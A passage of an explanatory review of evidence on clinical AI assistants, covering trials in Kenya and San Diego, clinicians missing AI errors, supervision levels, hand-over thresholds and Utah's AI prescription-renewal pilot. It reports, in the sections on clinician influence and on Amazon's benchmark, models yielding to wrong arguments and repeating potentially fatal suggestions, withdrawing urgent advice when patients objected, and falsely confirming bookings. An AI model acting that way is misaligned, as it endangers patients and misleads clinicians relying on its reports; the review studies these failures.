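Most illnesses seen in primary care pass on their own, so Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, argues that even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The Penda figures support this. Reviewers in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that would show up in a phone call within two weeks.

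Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating anaemia or high blood pressure. The trial excluded people who needed emergency care on arrival, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55. If Denniston is right, a trial with a longer follow-up and older or sicker patients should find a larger benefit.

The tool may also have had a benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They planned for enough patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions halve such a broad measure. This ambitious target seems to explain the uncertainty better than the failure rate does. They attribute the uncertainty partly to a lower rate than they expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly as planned. Bilal Mateen,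 the senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died, and reviewers blamed none of these events on the tool. The paper calls the tool safe but says the trial could not rule out rare harms. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, the trial would have had roughly a 40% chance of seeing no such case among its 4,693 patients with the tool. At that rate, 80 people a year would be harmed across Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

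A newer model might also have done better, since GPT-4o was already dated when the trial ended. OpenAI argued in July 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor", and the many sound alerts that clinicians ignored support that view. But the safety reports from the 2025 study are less clear. Staff filed seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three, AI Consult had raised an alert that might have helped, including one for a baby with low oxygen who died, though the clinician may never have seen that alert. In another three, it missed the problem, such as a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last, the notes contained too little information.

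Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running a current model on the notes from the trial's 196 treatment failures and a sample of its successes. If the model found many serious problems that GPT-4o missed, without many more false alarms, a trial comparing the two would be worthwhile. If it mostly raised the same alerts, getting clinicians to act on them would matter more.

Clinicians' decisions may also have improved less than their notes did. To find out, researchers could send actors with scripted symptoms to the clinics and record what the clinicians asked, prescribed and advised. If care improved as much as the notes, there would have to be another explanation.

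Finally, the comparison group may have benefited from the tool too. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians without AI Consult may have been using it the week before. In that study, the share of visits where the tool's first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. The two groups also worked side by side. Randomising whole clinics that had never used the tool would avoid this problem but require many more clinics.

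### Trials in hospitals

Serious outcomes are more common in hospitals, so a trial there can detect a difference with fewer patients. But choosing an outcome is still difficult. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and those that matter most to patients, such as death, which also depends on many other factors.

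*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 301 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at two emergency departments in San Diego. When a patient left hospital, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked the record against a US government standard for sepsis care. Experts reviewed the result, and the emergency physician received an email explaining anything that had gone wrong. Physicians in the comparison group received feedback only on the few cases the hospital reported to the government, usually three to four months later.

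Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients whose physicians received the fast feedback and 70.1% of other patients. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

Most of the improvement came from better compliance with a rule about giving a large volume of fluid. Physicians can meet it by giving the fluid or by recording a good reason to give less, such as heart failure. The increase in patients who received the full volume was not statistically significant, so physicians may mainly have become better at documenting their reasons for giving less. Boussina and colleagues cite a review that found no good evidence that meeting the standard improves survival.

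The groups were also uneven, with 180 patients in one and 121 in the other, which the researchers attribute to shift patterns and staff departures. A physician who assessed Boussina and colleagues' trial for a McMaster University rating service pointed out that the emergency physicians knew which group they were in, which could have influenced which patients entered the study.

The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned trial of 1,000 intensive care patients in Massachusetts. It will test an assistant that advises clinicians during treatment. Its main outcome is a combined count of medical errors, so even a clear success would not by itself show that more patients survive.

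## Do clinicians catch the assistant's mistakes?

Clinicians miss many of an assistant's mistakes and ignore much of its good advice. Their review makes an assistant safer but doesn't remove all the risk. How much it helps depends largely on whether the clinician can still form an independent opinion after reading what the assistant wrote.

### Errors in drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, expecting clinicians to correct any mistakes before sending them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained a serious error. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, and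 one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Only five doctors noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. It was probably hard to spot because general advice about stomach viruses looks fine on its own. To notice it, a doctor had to reread the patient's message and reconsider the diagnosis, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

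All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, the problem could be worse in practice, where serious errors are probably rarer than four in 18. But doctors may take more care with real patients.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients in real use. This low rate limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show whether the professionals discarded the drafts that contained errors.

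### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been taught about AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) puts the resulting loss of accuracy at 14 to 18 percentage points.

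Part of that gap of 14 to 18 points comes from the correct suggestions that helped the comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much worse flawed advice is than no advice. But only about 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger than the average.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop may be a different size with language models, because checking a written treatment plan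 is a different task from reading a mammogram.

### The Kenyan adoption study

Researchers planted the errors in those trials, whereas a study from Kenya looked at errors that an assistant made by itself with real patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a prospective study in which harmful advice appeared in 7.8% of visits and clinicians fully or partly adopted that advice 59% of the time.

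The original study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, differs from this description in two details. It was retrospective, meaning doctors reviewed the records afterwards, and the correct figure is 58% (67 of 115 visits). The 59% probably comes from adding two rounded percentages, 22% for full adoption and 37% for partial adoption.

The study covers 1,469 visits to Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when clinicians were using the first version of AI Consult, which had no Kenyan guidelines in its instructions. The study's figures therefore don't describe the version tested in either the 2025 study of the rebuilt tool or the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, both of which came later.

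| Harmful advice | Visits |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician fully adopted it | 25 |
| Clinician partly adopted it | 42 |
| Clinician did not act on it | 48 |

Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis.

Clinicians acted on only 22% of the tool's beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful advice. If the figures are taken at face value, clinicians were more than twice as likely to follow bad advice as good.

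Much of this difference has a less alarming explanation. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had classed as major, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change of plan, so the comparison exaggerates how attractive bad advice is. Even so, the tool sometimes approved mistakes it was meant to catch.

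Some of the tool's other errors were easy to spot. In one record, it expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It is much harder for clinicians to notice when the tool agrees with their own mistake.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

The randomised trial within the NOHARM project tested doctors on the same cases as the AI systems. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US generalist physicians, and each wrote treatment plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything, including AI.

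The doctors scored higher when AI was available, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they made little use of the chatbot. Some never consulted it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who sent more messages did not score higher.

Wu and colleagues then read the transcripts of the 222 cases in which a doctor had consulted GPT-5.4. The doctors had left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their final plans. The researchers calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it, apparently because each had included things the other had missed.

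That calculation probably overstates what doctors lost. NOHARM's grader rewards complete lists, and a doctor may leave out an action because it seems obvious or can wait. The trial also shows a larger gap between doctors who used AI and those who didn't, but the doctors who chose to use it may have been more skilled or had different cases.

The trials with planted errors, however, show the danger of adding every AI recommendation. The two findings are compatible because the AI's error rates differed. GPT-5.4 was usually right about the NOHARM cases, so a doctor who accepted all its recommendations would have done better on average, but would also have accepted the rare dangerous one.

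### When two readers make the same mistake

Suppose a clinician and an assistant each make a mistake in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases (10% × 10%). That rises to 10% if they always fail on the same cases, and the clinician will then catch none of the assistant's mistakes.

The important figure is the share of the assistant's errors that the clinician misses. If the assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a clinician who errs 10% of the time, independently of the assistant, would miss ten of them. Doctors in the drafted-reply simulation missed 65% at best, and at that rate 65 of the 100 errors would get through.

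Even the 1% is optimistic, because it assumes that every disagreement is resolved correctly. If errors are independent, only the assistant is wrong in 90 of the 1,000 cases and only the clinician is wrong in another 90. Somebody has to work out who is right in each of those 180 cases. A clinician who always deferred to the assistant, or never did, would still be wrong 10% of the time.

Clinicians and AI assistants are likely to make some of the same mistakes, since a case that confuses one is likely to confuse the other. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also note that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too. But they cite another study, of 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed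 from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. This supports having a person check a model's answer, provided that the person hasn't already adopted it.

In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed that hospitals measure the overlap before adopting an assistant. Clinicians would first record their diagnosis and plan without help. The hospital would then run the model on the same information and compare both answers with an agreed standard. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind that uses a hospital's own cases, so they illustrate the proposal with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

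| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven of the same cases. They share 15 errors, about twice that number. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number, and this model exceeds that limit.

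That threshold seems too strict. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could prevent many errors despite the overlap. The test also needs a very large sample. By the proposal's estimate, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge that many. The proposal's suggestion of a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm is more useful, because a shared error about a cold matters much less than one about sepsis.

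The audit would also have to include clinicians working with the model, as Amoei and colleagues recognise, because the overlap can grow once clinicians see the model's answers and the model is given theirs.

### Clinicians also sway the model

A model can also follow the clinician, which is the reverse of automation bias. In March 2026, Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, testing eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first gave its own list of possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the case again with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

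The model's list included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list came from an expert. Some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the researchers substituted a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the model included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when it worked alone.

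The losses of individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Letting GPT-5 reason more before it answered cut its loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but the same approach made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, some of which expert raters thought could kill the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

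A model that rarely gives in to wrong arguments may also reject valid corrections. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o changed its correct answer 97% of the time. It also accepted every valid correction. GPT-5 with reasoning changed a correct answer only about 6–7% of the time, but accepted only about 27% of valid corrections. These models now have successors, so a hospital would need to test the one it plans to use.

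These results may help explain why AI Consult endorsed clinicians' mistakes at Penda. It ran on GPT-4o, the model whose accuracy fell most in this experiment, and it read the clinician's notes before commenting, so it was poorly placed to give an independent second opinion. The Penda study did not test this explanation.

### Committing to a view first

If reading the AI's answer biases clinicians, one remedy is to have them write down their own answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested the order in which the physician and the AI answer, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The system compared the physician's analysis with its own and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed.

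| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physician sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with AI whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own answer. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference.

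This is weak evidence against having physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's analysis. The AI was usually right, so its influence usually helped. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. Answering first is meant to protect the patient when the AI is wrong, and the trial was not designed to measure that.

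The order of answering also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who shows the model their diagnoses before it answers may therefore mistake repetition for independent confirmation.

It would be better for the clinician and the assistant to answer separately before their answers are compared. Hospital software would have to give the assistant the patient's history and test results but withhold the clinician's current diagnosis and plan. This is difficult because a note may mention the suspected diagnosis in its first line, and a referral or drug order can reveal it.

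When the model's input has to include the clinician's reasoning, adding a statement of doubt can help. Lopez and colleagues added wording such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for three models. The models regained most or all of their lost ability to include the correct diagnosis, and they still benefited from expert input. But the wording did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. This approach also depends on clinicians knowing when to doubt themselves.

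### Independent AI opinions

Another remedy is to ask other models whether the first one is right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating was the average judgment of three models from different families.

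Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising because, unlike a general disclaimer, the cues help the reader decide which answer to doubt.

The light may work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer. But if ChatGPT makes a mistake because the case is hard, the other three may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A false green light could make the physician less careful than they would be without a light. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

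A hospital could also run a single model several times and keep only the recommendations that recur. Lopez and colleagues kept those that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. But it removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested. This could be a serious drawback because omissions already cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The method also cannot remove an error that a model makes consistently. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

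### Targeted review and workload

No clinician can examine hundreds of AI outputs with equal care. Amoei and colleagues propose focusing on outputs with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or answers that change from one run to the next, and on patients with rare, unusual or urgent problems.

Warning signs in the patient's information are likely to be more useful for triggering a review than those in the draft. Software that checked only the wording of the reply about a stomach bug would probably not have flagged it, but the child's symptoms could have prompted a review.

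Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending cases where the clinician and the model disagree to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer. In their hypothetical example, this would require at least 140 extra reviews per 1,000 patients. It could still miss some of the 15 cases in which both the clinician and the model were wrong, because cases where they made the same mistake wouldn't be sent for review.

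Extra reviews take time, and AI drafts don't always save time. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% received no reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. Hospitals could start by having the AI draft replies only to messages that need them.

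Limiting how many outputs each clinician checks is also sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report having made a major error. The survey doesn't show that a lighter workload would help physicians catch an assistant's mistakes, and none of the trials described here varied the number of outputs a doctor had to review. Researchers could repeat the drafted-reply simulation with 20, 50 and 100 messages per session and a realistic share of faulty drafts. If doctors missed many more errors in the longer sessions, hospitals would have a basis for setting a limit.

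## When should an assistant hand over to a human clinician?

An assistant should hand a case over to a clinician when the expected harm of missing an illness is greater than that of a needless referral. For serious illnesses, that can mean handing over when the chance of illness is only a few per cent. A safe assistant will therefore raise many false alarms, and the staff time needed to deal with them depends mainly on how closely clinicians supervise the assistant.

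### Four levels of supervision

The table runs from the least autonomy for the assistant to the most.

| The clinician... | Can catch | Will probably miss | Staff time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches the conversation live | Bad advice before the patient acts on it | Problems that never come up in the conversation | The whole conversation |
| Approves each output before the patient sees it | Wrong diagnoses and plans | Plausible errors, and patients who get worse while waiting | Part of a consultation for every patient |
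| Reviews flagged cases | Problems the software recognises | Everything it doesn't flag | A few minutes per alert |
| Audits a sample afterwards | Faults that recur | Most individual errors | A few minutes per sampled case |

Some products fall between these levels. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Mo also excludes high-risk conversations.

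### Watching live

Google's research assistant AMIE has had the closest supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston. 100 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat in the five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received a transcript and summary of the chat.

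A physician watched all 100 chats through a shared screen, with instructions to stop a chat if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the chats met these criteria.

Although there were no safety stops, the supervisors spoke up in three cases, two of which concerned escalation. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

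If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. These patients were also at lower risk than average, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two more patients started a chat and then turned out to have an excluded problem, because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. An assistant that relies on the booking reason to screen out risky cases would miss patients like these.

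The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made care safer or better than in an ordinary appointment. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used AMIE. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

Brodeur and colleagues call this supervision resource-intensive. A physician had to follow the whole chat and then talk with the patient, all before the appointment. That much supervision makes sense for an early trial, but it can't relieve a shortage of doctors.

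### Approving the advice first

In 2025, Vedadi and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that withholds individual advice until a physician approves it. AMIE takes the patient's history, while a second AI agent checks each of its replies and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. AMIE then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit both, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

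The study compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors working under the same restrictions, using 60 scenarios played by actors. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' list, while the human groups asked about 40–52%. Physicians accepted AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases.

That high acceptance rate is weak evidence of safety, because clinicians miss many errors in AI drafts. Independent physicians rated the overseeing physician's decision favourably in only half of the AMIE cases, and inappropriate editing was the most common problem. The edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in four cases and made it worse in 13. The overseeing physicians did correct invented details, so review has some use, but these results suggest that a busy doctor can spend time on a draft without making it safer.

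Review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But physicians found reviewing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

They also wanted more ways to escalate. The screen let them send the message or request a follow-up, but not contact the patient directly. One of AMIE's notes failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. The arrangement also needs an exception for emergencies. Otherwise, a ban on individual advice could stop the assistant from telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance until a doctor has read the note.

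### Reviewing only flagged cases

Having clinicians see only the cases that software flags saves a lot of staff time. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARElink)* (Adjei, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diabetes in pregnancy that works this way. Patients chat with an assistant on WhatsApp, and software sends possible emergencies to a "Priority Cases" panel on the clinician's dashboard. In one example, a woman nine months pregnant reports dizziness and bleeding after a fall.

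Flagging the patient's message protects her only if someone sees the flag on the panel in time. Adjei and colleagues describe a workflow in which clinicians review these findings while documenting a visit, which could be far too late for her. Their paper reports no patient outcomes.

The other weakness is that clinicians never see what the software fails to flag. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested how well assistants recognise cases that need attention. It ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios, producing 12,000 conversations. Another model played the patient, and the assistant could look up a simulated record, book appointments, request refills and message the doctor.

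Two models graded each conversation from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. For triage, they considered whether the assistant had asked enough questions, understood the symptoms and recommended the right level of care. Triage pass rates ranged from 32% for two Qwen3 models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of conversations on clinical safety but only 36% on triage.

Nearly all the models escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated history made an administrative request. Vatanparvar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change pharmacy but has worsening symptoms and suicidal thoughts on record. Assistants often made this kind of change without asking how the patient was. Some of the weakest models correctly recommended urgent care, then withdrew the advice when the patient objected.

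The exact pass rates deserve some caution. The two grading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also tested and ranked first and second overall. Clinicians who graded a sample of the conversations gave triage scores about half a point higher on average than the models did, so they might have passed more conversations. Two-thirds of the scenarios were deliberately complicated, and newer models may do better.

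Better instructions also help. The Amazon team told an assistant to screen patients before acting and made other changes, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure. The team wrote those instructions using results from the same benchmark, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. Still, much of the problem seems fixable without a new model, which is encouraging.

### How likely must serious illness be?

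The threshold from the triage experiments by Yamin and colleagues works for any kind of referral. Let *p* be the probability of serious illness, *C_f* the cost of a needless referral and *C_m* the cost of a missed case, including the harm to the patient. Handing over is better when the expected cost of a missed case, *p* × *C_m*, exceeds that of a needless referral, (1 − *p*) × *C_f*, which means when:

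*p* > *C_f* / (*C_f* + *C_m*)

If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a needless call from a nurse, the assistant should arrange the call whenever the probability that the patient has the condition exceeds 1%. A needless emergency department visit is worse than a needless call. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold for sending the patient there rises to 10/109, or about 9%. An assistant therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of help it can offer.

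The rule also explains why "hand over when uncertain" is a poor instruction. An assistant may be 95% confident that a headache is harmless, but a 5% chance of a bleed around the brain is more than enough to justify a referral. An assistant's confidence can also be unreliable. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

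The formula works only if a referral prevents the harm and the assistant can estimate *p*. The second condition fails when a crucial fact is missing, such as the invented patient's potassium result. Fixed rules can cover some of these cases. Software could send every potassium result above 6 to a clinician as soon as it arrived, regardless of the patient's question or the model's assessment.

### The burden of false alarms

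Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 queries in a year and 1% of them describe emergencies. It recognises 90% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and treats 90% of the other queries as non-emergencies (its specificity).

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands over | 9,000 | 99,000 | 108,000 |
| Doesn't hand over | 1,000 | 891,000 | 892,000 |

The assistant correctly classifies 90% of emergencies and 90% of non-emergencies, but only one alert in 12 is a real emergency because non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 99 to one. By the rule above, these alerts are still worth raising, on average, if a missed emergency does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless referral.

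If a clinician spends five minutes on each alert, the 108,000 alerts take 9,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five full-time clinicians. Reading all 1,000,000 conversations at the same speed would take more than 83,000 hours. Auditing a random 1% of the unflagged conversations would take about 740 hours and find only about ten of the 1,000 missed emergencies, so an audit can reveal a problem with the assistant but won't help many of the patients affected.

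Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 9,900, and almost half of all alerts would then be real. The assistant could become more specific by asking a few more questions before handing over, as long as this doesn't delay help for someone who is obviously in danger. A less cautious assistant would also raise fewer alerts, but it would miss more emergencies.

Staffing has to match the number of alerts. If a service has enough clinicians for only half of them, real emergencies will wait behind false alarms, and a needless referral will delay another patient's care.

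### What a complete hand-over needs

"Please contact your doctor" leaves all the work to the patient. A complete hand-over has a named recipient, the relevant facts, a deadline and confirmation that someone acted. For the patient with high potassium, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Recipient | The duty doctor at her practice, with a named deputy |
| Facts | Potassium 6.2 yesterday; takes lisinopril and spironolactone; tired; no repeat test on record |
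| Deadline | A clinician speaks to her within an hour |
| Confirmation | The doctor records that she has been reached and the repeat test and heart tracing arranged; otherwise the case goes to the deputy |

She also needs to know what is happening, and to call emergency services if she faints or her heartbeat becomes irregular while she waits.

Sending the facts to a clinician isn't enough, because the clinician may not read them in time. In the Boston study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. These were routine summaries, and clinicians would probably read urgent alerts more reliably. But if a quarter of the 9,000 correct alerts in the example went unread, 2,250 emergencies would get no response,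 more than twice as many as the assistant missed.

The facts should also be quick to read. Hospitals often use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), and Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that its routine use improves patient safety. For this patient, the potassium result belongs in the first line.

Confirmation of a handover has to come from the clinician or the booking system, because a model's own account can be wrong. In Amazon's tests, the weakest models sometimes gave patients false confirmation that an appointment had been booked or a refill requested. Some of the Claude models repeatedly gave 2 July as the date of an appointment that the system had booked for 3 July. A message marked "read" isn't enough either, since a doctor can open an alert and be called away before acting on it.

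### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how far a state can reduce clinician review. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the US to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

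The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a phased plan for supervising an AI that renews prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the next, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the last, physicians check only a random sample. Throughout, the AI must hand over to a physician any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

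In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the concern about the pilot's first phase, but not about its later phases.

The American College of Physicians argues that a physician should review each renewal when it is requested, because a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a side effect. The Amazon results support that concern, since assistants often skipped the clinical questions when the request seemed administrative. Doctronic's AI, however, must ask about side effects, allergies and whether the drug is still working, so it should do better than a general assistant with no such procedure.

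The assistant may still lack important facts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the AI can work from a record of dispensed drugs without the patient's full health record. A dispensing record would list both of the invented patient's drugs but not her potassium result. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

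Its main argument is that ordinary prescription renewals often rely on little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after a brief look, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could leave some of them without their medicine. A needless hand-over can therefore harm patients as well as cost money.

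The office also argues that records matter less here because the list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument for optional records is less convincing because the same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners.

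The proposed rules for blood thinners are a good model for escalation. Before each refill, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a physician. The rule relies on the patient answering accurately, but not on the model's confidence.

Early results are modestly encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians therefore disagreed with a proposed renewal in about 6.5% of all cases. The sample was small and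 the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

Disagreement does not always mean danger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

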